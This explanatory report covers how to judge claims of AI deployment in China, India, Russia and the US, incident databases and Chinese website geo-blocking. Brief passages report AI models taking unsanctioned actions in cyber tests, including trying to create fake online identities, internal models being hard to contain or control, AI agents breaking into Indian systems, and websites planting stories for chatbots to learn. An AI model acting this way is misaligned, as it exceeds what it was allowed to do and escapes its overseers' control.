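# AI deployment in China, India and Russia: why it gets less attention than in the United States, and what is known

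## What counts as deployment, and what evidence can show it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks such as recognizing faces, translating speech, writing computer code or steering a drone. Governments, companies and armed forces in China, India, Russia and the United States all use it, but English-language discussion of AI safety and military AI draws heavily on American cases, partly because American institutions publish so much and many foreign sources have become hard to reach. Claims about the other three countries often reach readers as a single sentence repeated from one outlet to the next. To judge such a claim, people need to roughly agree on what it means and what kind of record could establish it.

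Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, as opposed to announcing, funding, ordering or testing it. A company that runs a model only for its own engineers has deployed it without releasing it. Official usage can be looser. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sorts American agencies' AI uses into pre-deployment (in development or acquisition), pilot (a limited trial), deployed and retired. It counts a use as operational if the agency is actively authorizing it or using it, so permission alone can be enough.

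It also matters who uses a system, and on whom. Civilian use includes businesses, hospitals, schools and ordinary public services. Internal-security use is by police, border guards, prisons and agencies that watch a country's own residents. Military use is by the armed forces and ranges from payroll software to missile guidance, so the phrase "military AI" is imprecise. The same product can have uses in more than one category. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, includes facial recognition at airports and the analysis of veterans' benefit claims among federal uses. The first is a security use and the second a civilian one, though a single vendor could sell both. The Defense Department used Claude, a general-purpose model from the American company Anthropic, then cut back its use and labeled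 the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

### The six stages of evidence

A newspaper might report that "the army has an AI drone swarm". The example is invented, but the use of "has" is typical, and it could mean that a minister mentioned a swarm in a speech, that a contract was signed, that a swarm was demonstrated at a trade fair, or that a combat unit is equipped with one. The table lists six stages that the evidence for such a claim can reach, and the wording that each would justify.

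| Stage | What can establish it | What a careful writer could then print |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Speech, strategy, press release, budget request, request for proposal | "The army says it wants an AI drone swarm." |
| Ordered | Award notice, signed contract, supplier's accounts | "The army has ordered a drone swarm from a named company." |
| Tested | Dated test report, footage from an identifiable range, a trial that outsiders watched | "In May the army flew 40 drones together at a test range." |
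| Issued to users | Delivery or training records, photographs of the equipment with a known unit | "One battalion has received the swarm." |
| Used in practice | Operational logs, wreckage, footage with a confirmed place and date, testimony from operators or people affected | "The battalion flew the swarm during a border operation." |
| Shown to work | Independent evaluation in realistic conditions, with failures counted | "Under radio jamming the swarm found 24 of 30 hidden vehicles; piloted drones found 19." |

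A request for proposal is a public notice in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites bids. It belongs with the announcements because it shows intent, not possession. An award notice names the winning supplier, which is enough to classify the claim as "ordered" even if nothing has been built yet. Ten newspaper reports that all rely on one ministry press release don't change the claim's classification.

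"Tested" can refer to two different activities. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, separates developmental testing, which checks a system against its design requirements, from operational testing, in which ordinary troops try the system under conditions close to those of real service. A swarm can pass a developmental test on a calm day over an empty range and still be useless to a battalion. Evidence for a claim about AI also has to show that the drones adjusted to one another or to their surroundings, because a video of a hundred drones in formation may come from a light show in which each drone follows a path that an engineer computed beforehand. The evidence should also show whether a person or the software chose the targets.

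People also confuse giving employees a system with employees using it. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in 2026 that more than three quarters of the major federal agencies had reported deploying a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. This shows that the employees had access to a chatbot, but it would take login figures or a record of the work they did with it to show that they used it.

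The Pentagon has an unusually explicit standard for "shown to work". Its independent weapons-testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), asks whether a system is "operationally effective, suitable, survivable, and lethal". This means asking whether troops can accomplish the mission with the system and can operate and maintain it in the field, and whether it withstands attack and destroys its intended target. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office also says it wants testers to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to do so. An AI tool that gives correct answers too slowly, or to an operator who has stopped trusting it, would fail on those grounds.

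Programs do not always pass through these stages in order. Soldiers may fly a drone that volunteers bought and no ministry ordered. An army may rush a system into combat before anyone has tested it properly, so combat use does not prove that the system works. The stages rank what an outsider can show, and a claim belongs at the highest stage its evidence supports.

### Open sources, open weights, frontier models and compute

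Open-source research relies on publicly available information, such as tenders, budgets, company filings, satellite images and soldiers' own videos. The term is unrelated to open-source software. A news story based on unnamed insiders may be right, but it is not open-source research, because readers cannot check the evidence themselves.

The AI models behind chatbots consist largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer sets by training the model on data. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and test the model, which is then called open-weight. Outsiders can therefore get unusually good evidence of what the model can do without the developer's help. They still have poor evidence of its use, because download counts do not show whether a ministry, a hospital or only hobbyists rely on it.

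A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialized chips, usually thousands of them in a data center, and large data centers are hard to hide. An organization's compute roughly limits what it could do with AI, but is weaker evidence of what it has done, because the same chips can run a translation service or a system that searches drone video for targets.

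### What the United States discloses

The most detailed American records are budgets. The Defense Department, which the present administration calls the Department of War, publishes its research spending line by line, to the nearest thousand dollars. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes requests for $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance" and $46 billion for AI infrastructure, mainly compute that the government would own. Only about $16.9 billion of the drone money would buy unmanned systems. Another $14.4 billion would pay for defenses against drones, and $13.5 billion for logistics. The nearest American counterpart of the invented swarm is a $4.5 billion item for the software and control systems that let autonomous machines operate together.

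The department did not yet have any of this money when it published the budget. In September, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the AI and drone funds as money the department had proposed that Congress provide through separate legislation. The budget therefore places the American swarm at "announced", one of the six stages. At a briefing in April, Jules Hurst, the department's acting comptroller, said its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was already "testing different systems and orchestration tools for autonomy" with companies. This would put the swarm at "tested", but the evidence is an official's statement, not a test report. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that the group's budget would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, and that officials have been "tight-lipped" about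 its progress since its creation in 2025. Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney, another official at the briefing, explained that research money can also buy equipment, though typically not in large lots, so a budget line marked "research" may include purchases that the label doesn't show.

Names in budgets can mislead as well. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the list of research programs, includes three Army lines for early-stage research with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their titles. Together they received $68.2 million for 2026. The 2027 request for all three is blank, although the department as a whole requested record AI spending for that year. The Army may have dropped the work or moved it under other names, and the list does not show which. Anyone who estimates another country's military AI effort by searching its budgets or tenders for the word "AI"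 can be misled in the same way.

US civilian agencies list their AI uses in a public inventory. A 2020 executive order first required this, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) is a typical entry, with downloadable spreadsheets for 2024 and 2025. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

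That total includes uses that were not deployed. FedScoop found that most were still in pre-deployment or pilot phases, and that agencies had already retired about 9% of them. Growth is also hard to measure. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting, chiefly the inclusion of research projects. Government Executive reported an overall rise of 105%, while FedScoop reported nearly 70%. They must have started from different totals for 2024, since a 70% rise implies about 2,100 uses and Government Executive counted from 1,757. Both figures describe a well-documented democracy with a standard reporting form, so a single growth rate for AI use in any country is worth checking for changes in how uses were counted.

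Auditors check some of these records. In an earlier review, GAO compared the inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the federal rules and recommended that 15 of them supply missing information. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommended that the Defense Department improve its own inventory process. GAO also audits individual purchases. According to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, the April 2026 audit covered 13 purchases at the Defense Department and other agencies, and found that agencies were not regularly collecting lessons from what they bought.

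Court cases can reveal information that agencies don't volunteer, because the parties file contracts, letters and sworn statements to support their claims. In the dispute between Anthropic and the US government, such filings would be more useful than press coverage. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, reported that the White House had been "slapped down" over its attempt to ban the company's products. A press summary like this shows that there was a dispute, but not which offices had used Claude or for what.

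Companies disclose a good deal about their own models, usually in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its abilities, the developer's tests and the faults they found. Anthropic also publishes risk reports. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) covered a 186-page one from August 2026, along with OpenAI's decision to slow the release of its model Astra over possible cybersecurity dangers. These self-reports are more credible when outsiders can test the same models. Some of the best public evidence on American models comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body. It documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

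### What the United States withholds

The inventory does not cover military AI, because OMB exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, along with AI in national security systems elsewhere in government. Civilian agencies may also withhold entries that disclosure law protects from release, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. Published entries can also become less detailed over time. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs gave more detail on its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025.

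The public defense budget shows how much spending is classified, but little about what the money is for. In the Department of War's research request, $58.7 billion of $343.7 billion, about 17%, goes to "Classified Programs", up from $37.2 billion the year before. How much of that concerns AI is not public. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’27 Budget Requests Compare* found $74.3 billion for unspecified classified programs outside the research list, in the department's budget overview. Even a budget line with AI in its name can have almost no public detail. The explanation for the $2.4 billion "AI-Enabled Deterrence" request is that the money will "accelerate disruptive capabilities", with details at a higher classification. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the Defense Department turned on Anthropic, but outsiders cannot see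 how anyone uses the models on those networks. In June a presidential directive called for deeper partnerships with AI companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. The directive is evidence that an instruction was given, but most of what follows from it will also happen out of public view.

Evidence that weapons work is also getting scarcer. The Defense Secretary cut nearly 100 civilian posts at DOT&E in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office oversaw 173 programs that year. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff describe taking on more programs than before, some in fields they do not know, and warn that troops may receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also fear that the military services could use a faster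 purchasing route to avoid some operational tests. The 2027 budget request would cut funding for operational testing from $336 million to $112 million. As spending on autonomy rises, it may become harder to document whether new American systems that are "used in practice" are also "shown to work".

Companies also withhold information, both about what their AI can do and about how they use it. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had a stronger unreleased system, "Model 2", which its staff used "heavily" for coding and other work and which it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). This is deployment without release, and the public knows of it only because the company disclosed it. By November the gap between internal and public models had apparently widened. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models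 are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described internal models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones, and hard to contain or control in tests.

The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their account of the failed controls. Public evidence does support what they say about capability. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Some employees want the companies to keep their strongest models internal permanently. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also leaves outsiders little to measure, and tests of only the models on sale give a lower bound on what American companies can do.

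## Testing whether the three countries get less attention, and why

People often claim that AI in China, India and Russia gets less attention than AI in the United States. Whether they are right depends on the kind of attention, because a country can get a lot of one kind and almost none of another. Attention can mean news stories, research by academics and think tanks, safety evaluations, or the records a few organizations keep of AI incidents, which are cases where an AI system harmed someone or nearly did.

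### What can be counted

The claim that the three countries get less attention is weakest for safety evaluation, at least for China. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by the Stanford University institute HAI, includes a test of how often 26 models give a false answer when they could have declined to answer. Fifteen of the models are American, seven are Chinese, and the rest come from South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. None are from India or Russia. A model from China's Ant Group has the lowest error rate of the 15 listed on another test, which checks summaries of news articles for invented facts. Many Chinese models are open-weight, which makes them easy for outsiders to test, but the scores are not evidence that the models are used.

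Counts of research papers are harder to interpret. Stanford HAI counted papers on privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety at six leading AI conferences. In 2025 the conferences accepted 812 from China and 394 from the United States. India and Russia were outside the top ten, so neither had more than 29. A year earlier the United States had 788 and China 322. The two countries nearly swapped totals, which might reflect a real surge in Chinese work or an error in the data, so neither year is reliable on its own. The count also assigns papers to countries by where their authors work, so a paper from Beijing on protecting training data adds to China's total even if it doesn't cover how people in China use AI.

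Some policy research leaves out one or more of the three countries. A survey of business leaders that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey covers India but has no responses from China. The procurement data in Stanford HAI's policy chapter come from the United States and Europe. The United States is sometimes left out too. Neither it nor China has taken part in UNESCO's assessments of how ready countries are to govern AI, which mostly cover Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and parts of Asia.

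Most people who make the claim probably have news coverage in mind, but good counts of that by country are scarce. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups stories into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, rather than by country. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries and include none of the three, also runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a running list drawn from the news, which offers a small sample. Of 17 consecutive entries dated 9 and 10 November 2026, three concern the United States, three South Korea, two Australia, one China, one India and none Russia. The Chinese entry is about automated ports, which Western officials fear could become a security risk abroad. One of the American entries is about Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-center parts. Two days are too few to estimate any country's share of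 coverage, but the sample fits a familiar pattern in which rivalry with China makes news, and none of the 17 entries is about an AI system harming someone in China.

So the claim fails for Chinese commercial models and the US-China race, which both get heavy coverage. It holds up better for Chinese military use, Russian civilian AI and most Indian deployment. None of the counts above would include an AI system inside the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, because testers can't obtain it and its failures in training rarely become public. Military AI can get into incident records when reporters cover a war, as happened with the targeting systems that Israel reportedly used. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) used ten incidents to test when governments should alert one another. Its Russian cases are propaganda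 operations aimed at foreigners and linked to Russia's military intelligence service. In one of them, a network of more than 280 websites planted stories for chatbots to learn from. A failure that affected people inside Russia, such as a faulty credit-scoring system at a Russian bank, would be much less likely to reach an English-language list.

### How the incident databases collect their cases

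The AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020, depends on reports, usually news articles, that anyone can submit. Human editors decide whether each report describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) instructs editors to consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The harm may be only alleged, but someone must have documented it publicly. The database will therefore miss any failure that a ministry, a company or an army keeps secret.

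A small group submits most of the reports to the AIID. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues. Two years earlier, four named people had supplied about half of all incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) by Agarwal and Nene, two researchers at Indian government institutes. The Guardian was first on their list of report sources, followed by The Verge, The New York Times and The Washington Post.

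The database's founder wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) that the collection reflected the "geographic biases of incident submitters", most of whom lived in the English-speaking world. He also admitted a bias toward certain companies. The database then belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with many technology companies as members, and people at its partner organizations had reported much of the early data. This was a major reason Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft were near the top of the list.

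A year later, McGregor and Varela (2022) announced a fix in *Multilingual Incident Reporting*, under which the AIID would accept reports in 133 languages, including Chinese, Hindi and Russian, and machine-translate them into English and Spanish. They called the translations between those two languages "interpretable, but awkward and inconsistent", and warned that translation software can make serious errors, citing a Google tool that had turned the title of a book by South Korea's first minister of culture into an obscenity.

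Translation only helps once somebody has found a foreign article and submitted it. Four years later, Stanford HAI still described the AI Incident Database's coverage as skewed toward English-language media. Having an editor search for foreign cases seems to make more difference. In a 2026 roundup (AI Incident Database, 2026), the database's editor described "concentrated searches" of Balkan news and fact-checking sites for cases it had missed. In the next roundup, Atherton (2026) reported 148 new incidents, with a noticeable cluster from Kosovo. The cluster was presumably a result of the searches, rather than of AI becoming much more dangerous in Kosovo that summer. Someone with good Hindi or Russian and a few free months might find missed cases from India or Russia in the same way.

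The OECD automates nearly all of this work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process starts with Event Registry, a news service that goes through more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant. A larger model then sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where harm could plausibly occur. Another model writes a summary and assigns a country, using three articles from different outlets. The software ranks each outlet within its own country, which should stop big American newspapers from crowding out other outlets.

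With this method, the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, while the AIID's numbering had reached only 1,618 by the end of July. The monitor can also count the same event twice, because an article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry. The method has also changed. The OECD describes the system it used before November 2024 as relying on a feed of English articles. It is relabeling the older entries, but a jump in Chinese or Indian cases around that date could still come from the change. The OECD expects the monitor to hold only a subset of the world's incidents.

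Studies that reuse these databases have the same gaps. MIT's incident charts are based on reclassified AIID reports, so they can't confirm a pattern found in the AIID. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws 1,331 cases involving children from three databases that rely mostly on English-language sources. It does not record countries, and it warns against treating its figures as global.

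### Incidents per ten million internet users

The AIID has no country field, but the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) does. Agarwal and Nene tallied its 905 entries by country as of 5 May 2024. Their tally is two and a half years old, and the databases have grown a good deal since, so it is better for comparing countries than for describing the present. The table divides each country's count by its number of internet users, using rounded approximations for 2024. An error of 10% in any of these user totals would make little difference. The United States, for example, has 424 entries and about 320 million users, which gives about 13 entries per ten million users.

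| Country | AIAAIC entries | Internet users (approx.) | Entries per ten million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 320 million | 13 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 66 million | 9 |
| Russia | 18 or fewer | 130 million | 1.4 or less |
| China | 53 | 1.1 billion | 0.5 |
| India | 21 | 900 million | 0.2 |

Russia was not among the seven most common labels, and the seventh had 18 entries, so Russia's figure is an upper limit and the true figure could be close to zero. The American ratio is more than 25 times China's and more than 50 times India's.

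Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often a given amount of use does harm. The count therefore doesn't show that AI is 50 times as harmful in the United States as in India. Their example is American chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. Matching cases in the AIID rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. They estimate that the number of conversations in which a chatbot responded badly rose by a factor of about 1.7, while conversations on the subject roughly tripled. By these estimates, a conversation in 2025 was only a little more than half as likely to go wrong as one in 2024. They could make the estimates because OpenAI had published figures on its users. Google had released nothing comparable for Gemini as of May 2026.

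Dividing by internet users removes some of the effect of population, but it is a crude measure of exposure to AI. Face-recognition cameras scan people who have never been online, and internet users vary in how much they use chatbots. AIAAIC's country field is also ambiguous, because it can mean where a system came from or where its effects were felt. An American chatbot that misled someone in Delhi might count for either country. The American total also excludes 26 entries labeled "USA; Global". The ratio doesn't account for severity, since a fatal crash and a dispute over training data each count once.

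### Which explanations hold up

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a series of filters. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that AI was involved, record it and get the record to a person who will publicize it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and judged to be in scope. The usual explanations for uneven attention concern different filters, and more than one can be true.

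Language is the easiest explanation to test. The United Kingdom has about a seventeenth as many internet users as China but more AIAAIC entries, as one would expect if English-speaking submitters mostly record what they read. India complicates this explanation because it has the lowest ratio in the table, even though many of its national newspapers publish in English. Perhaps an article's language matters less than whether it appears in a newspaper that submitters already read. Harm to someone in a small Indian town may also be reported only in the local-language press, or not at all.

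Greater disclosure in the United States probably explains little of the difference in attention, because hardly any incidents come to light through a company's own reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 9,001 incidents to the securities filings of 328 companies and found that the organizations that made or used the AI had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents it could compare. American law requires listed companies, including foreign ones, to warn investors of serious risks, but half of the 1,901 incidents with filings before and after them were of a type that the company never disclosed. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to elections or the news. The AIID has also asked companies to respond publicly to incidents, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards,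 Benn and Zilka, 2025) found responses for only 5.8% of new ones.

Laws on reporting AI incidents don't explain the American lead either. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found such requirements only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York, and none of them requires anyone to publish the reports. The United States has abundant information that companies did not volunteer, from lawsuits, audits, vehicle-crash investigations and reporters. India has less information of this kind about AI. According to *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), India has no comprehensive AI law, and organizations there have little incentive to report failures. The Indian government can still choose to supply a case. In October 2026, CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, detected AI agents breaking into Indian organizations' systems, and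 the OECD monitor listed the breaches.

Press freedom and legal risk must affect reporting in China and Russia, though the incident counts can't show how much. Since 2022, Russians have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading what the state regards as false information about its armed forces, which discourages reporting on failures of military AI. Censorship affects some subjects much more than others. Stanford HAI cites a Chinese news site on the case of Jin Dong, an actor whose face scammers used in deepfake videos to deceive his fans, many of them older women. Even an embarrassing surveillance error can be reported. One of the AIID's early cases concerns a Chinese camera system that publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after it detected her face in an advertisement on a bus. Press freedom is a weak explanation for India, because its journalists face pressure but work in a far more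 open system than China's, and India still has fewer recorded incidents per user.

The location of researchers and funders probably has some effect on which countries get attention. The Partnership on AI started the AIID, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology built the database's first classification scheme, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the OECD's monitor. All three organizations are American. McGregor's account of how partner organizations filled the early database shows this effect. Yet if the conference counts are roughly right, China has many people who study AI safety, and English-language databases still don't have a correspondingly large number of Chinese cases. The location of the people who compile the records seems to matter more than the location of the researchers.

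Whether English speakers use a product explains a good deal of the difference in attention, especially within a single country. In 2024 the companies that appeared most often in the AIID as users of a harmful system were Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and the robotaxi company Cruise. American products also appear in other countries' incidents, such as ChatGPT or Claude in two of the three South Korean entries in the November sample. A Chinese chatbot that people in London or Chicago can download gets reviews, tests and complaints in English, while software that an Indian state government uses to check welfare claims gets none of these from abroad. This would explain the heavy attention to Chinese commercial models better than language or censorship would, since both should reduce it.

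Some people suspect that security funding also skews coverage of these countries, because governments and foundations pay for research on threats. Russian influence operations and Chinese ports are subjects one would expect such funding to favor. But a newspaper with no security funding would also choose stories about foreign threats to its own readers, so the pattern doesn't show that funding is the cause. The explanation is plausible but unproven, and testing it would require comparing grant records with what the same researchers published before and after they got the money.

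### Whether more attention to the United States is proportionate

The imbalance may be justified, though all of these explanations treat it as a distortion. The United States produced 50 leading models in 2025 to China's 30, and has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to AI News, a trade publication summarizing Stanford HAI's figures. If the main worry is what the most capable AI systems could do, it makes sense to focus on the companies that build them, and most of those are American. Some of these companies also have unreleased models that are stronger than any on sale. A safety researcher with limited time and funding could reasonably study American developers and mostly ignore Russian ones. This argument seems largely right for research on frontier models.

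The number of leading models explains incident records less well. The United States has fewer than twice as many leading models as China but eight times as many recorded incidents. Data centers seem to fit better, since the United States has more than ten times as many as China, but they vary enormously in size and many have little to do with AI. The British figure is harder to explain, because the United Kingdom has far fewer leading models than China but more recorded incidents.

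The argument also covers only some of the risks people worry about. A welfare system that wrongly cuts off payments can do great harm even with an old and simple model, and so can a drone that misidentifies its target. For harms like these, proportionate attention would depend on the number of people exposed and the stakes of each decision, and on population alone India and China would rank far above the United States. The attention they deserve also depends on how widely their governments, companies and armed forces use such systems and how often those systems fail. Those facts are missing where coverage is thin, so a low incident count can't justify giving a country less attention.

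## Finding sources on each country, and what has been closed off

A tender, a court file or a soldier's video may record the use or failure of an AI system that no English-language outlet has covered. The table lists the main kinds of public source on the three countries and the highest of the six stages of evidence that each kind can usually support on its own.

| Country | Source | Usually supports | Main weakness |
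|---|---|---|---|
| China | Policy documents | Announced | Almost nothing on the military |
| China | Procurement notices | Announced (requests) or ordered (awards) | No record of delivery or use |
| China | Academic papers | Tested | The authors report on their own laboratory work |
| China | PLA newspapers and social media accounts | Tested, sometimes issued to users | Editors pick flattering material |
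| Russia | Ministry statements and state media | Announced | Few figures that outsiders can check |
| Russia | Telegram channels | Used in practice, if the place and date hold up | Authors take sides and raise money |
| Russia | Captured equipment | Used in practice | Shows the hardware, rarely what the software did |
| India | Parliamentary answers | Announced or ordered | Short, and ministers can cite security |
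| India | Audit reports | Shown to work, or not to | Often years late |
| India | Tenders and stock-exchange filings | Announced or ordered | Loose use of the label "AI" |
| India | Press briefings | Announced | Often the only source for later news stories |

### Chinese government websites

China's ministries, courts and local governments publish a great deal online, but much of it is hard to load from abroad. To measure how much, Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tried to open all 13,508 addresses in China's official register of government websites from 14 locations in November 2025. Shanghai was the baseline, so that broken sites would not count as blocked. The other 13 locations included Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States, Germany, Nigeria and Brazil. He sent his requests through home internet connections, because websites often reject data-center traffic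 as spam, and gave each site three tries of 15 seconds.

From Shanghai, 91.3% of the sites loaded. From Hong Kong and Taiwan, about two thirds did. From everywhere else, fewer than half loaded, ranging from 46.7% in the Netherlands to 49.7% in South Africa.

Only a small part of this can be shown to be deliberate. Brussee found two common methods of geo-blocking, which means refusing access to a website based on the country a visitor connects from. Between 5.5% and 7% of sites returned a "forbidden" error to foreign visitors. For roughly another 2.8%, only directory servers inside China would translate the site's name into the numerical address a browser needs. Together the two methods blocked 1,125 sites, or 8.3%, for a visitor from the United States. Some sites that never answered might also have refused a request that reached them, so Brussee applied the 5.6% "forbidden" rate for all sites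 to this group and raised his estimate to 1,420 sites, or 10.5%. That may be slightly low, because the rate among sites that did respond was nearer 10%, which would bring the total to about 12%.

The largest group of failures, 38–40% of requests, timed out. Brussee traced one request from the Netherlands to a provincial department in Shaanxi. It reached China quickly, bounced between Huizhou, Beijing and Taiyuan, and got no further than Xi'an. Time-outs were most common on local government sites far from China's main internet gateways, and they tended to affect all of a city's sites or none. A censor would more likely have started with the national ministries, or with Xinjiang and Tibet, where time-outs were not especially common. Brussee could not see inside the network, and China's censorship system may add to the delays by inspecting traffic. Officials also have little reason to fix the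 problem, because central inspectors fail websites that leak secrets or load too slowly inside China but don't test them from abroad.

Deliberate blocking varies by site and over time. Anhui province has consistently blocked foreign visitors since October 2022, and the Supreme People's Court has done so since September 2023. Jiangxi province blocked its provincial sites in early 2025 but later reopened them. One site in Zhejiang shows foreign visitors a message that their IP address was blocked over a suspected attack, even if nobody has used that address to visit the site before. Brussee found no public Chinese policy that mentions geo-blocking, and he calls his evidence on motives circumstantial. Because the blocking is inconsistent, a document missing from one site may be on another, or may load through Hong Kong.

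The list of blocked sites also keeps changing. In June, Li (2026) reported in *China's 'Reverse Firewall'* that the websites of three ministries and the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, had become unreachable from many countries. Li writes for The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Communist Party, but anyone with internet connections in a few countries can check the claim.

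Brussee notes that the United States also blocks a range of its government and military websites to users in mainland China and Hong Kong, using the same directory method as some Chinese provinces. US Cyber Command has said that it began geo-blocking certain areas in 2017 to protect military sites. Researchers in China may therefore also be unable to check an American claim at its source.

### Chinese databases and the cost of publishing

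China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) is a large commercial database of Chinese journals and theses that researchers use to find out which military institutes work on AI and with whom. In March 2023, its foreign subscribers began to receive notice of changes to their access. *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies* (Messingschlager, 2026) says that the University of California's digital library announced a suspension of some CNKI resources that April, citing a government audit, and reported their return by April 2024. At least one large subscriber has therefore regained access, so descriptions of CNKI as closed to foreigners may be outdated.

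Company databases show who owns a supplier, for example whether an AI start-up belongs to a state arms group. Qichacha, one of the most important, accepts only Chinese phone numbers for registration, according to *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, a report Brussee co-wrote for the Berlin think tank MERICS. Chinese numbers are tied to identity documents, so this shuts out most foreigners without any geo-blocking. The financial data company Wind cut off foreign access to its company-registry data. In March 2023, China's internet regulator told providers to restrict other data as well, including patents, procurement documents and statistical yearbooks, according to the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank.

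American research may have helped prompt China's restrictions on access to its data. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported in May 2023 that the restrictions were partly a response to studies by American think tanks, which had alarmed senior officials in Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says* mentions studies of collaboration between the PLA and private companies, and The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) mentions studies of the PLA's use of AI. One of the think tanks, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had used CNKI. It called the disruption a loss for researchers and said it would carry on. China had been tightening its data laws since at least 2021, so some restrictions would probably have come anyway.

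Population statistics from Xinjiang are a clearer case. Foreign researchers used them as evidence of human rights violations, and MERICS found that at least three local governments then took down reports containing the data and later reposted them without the sensitive parts.

Publishing a finding can therefore cause everyone to lose access to its source. A researcher can save a copy in a public archive before publishing, which preserves the existing evidence but doesn't protect access to later data. Some might prefer to describe the source vaguely, which could keep it open for longer, but readers would have to take the claim on trust, and the work would no longer be open-source research.

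Some of the Chinese sources that think tanks used are still open. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a research nonprofit in Washington, draws on procurement contracts dated as late as January 2026. The PLA also still publishes detailed requests for proposal. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* suggests that it does this to reach commercial companies outside the traditional arms industry, which would otherwise not know what it wants to buy. If so, the PLA would lose suppliers by keeping its requests secret, and this source may last longer than others. But a request does not show that anything was delivered. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* examined records of military units seeking Nvidia hardware and could not tell whether any restricted items had arrived.

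Open-weight models have been the easiest Chinese source to access, but that may also change. In July 2026 China was considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). Under such limits, outsiders could still test the copies they already had, but these would be outdated within months.

### What remains readable about the PLA

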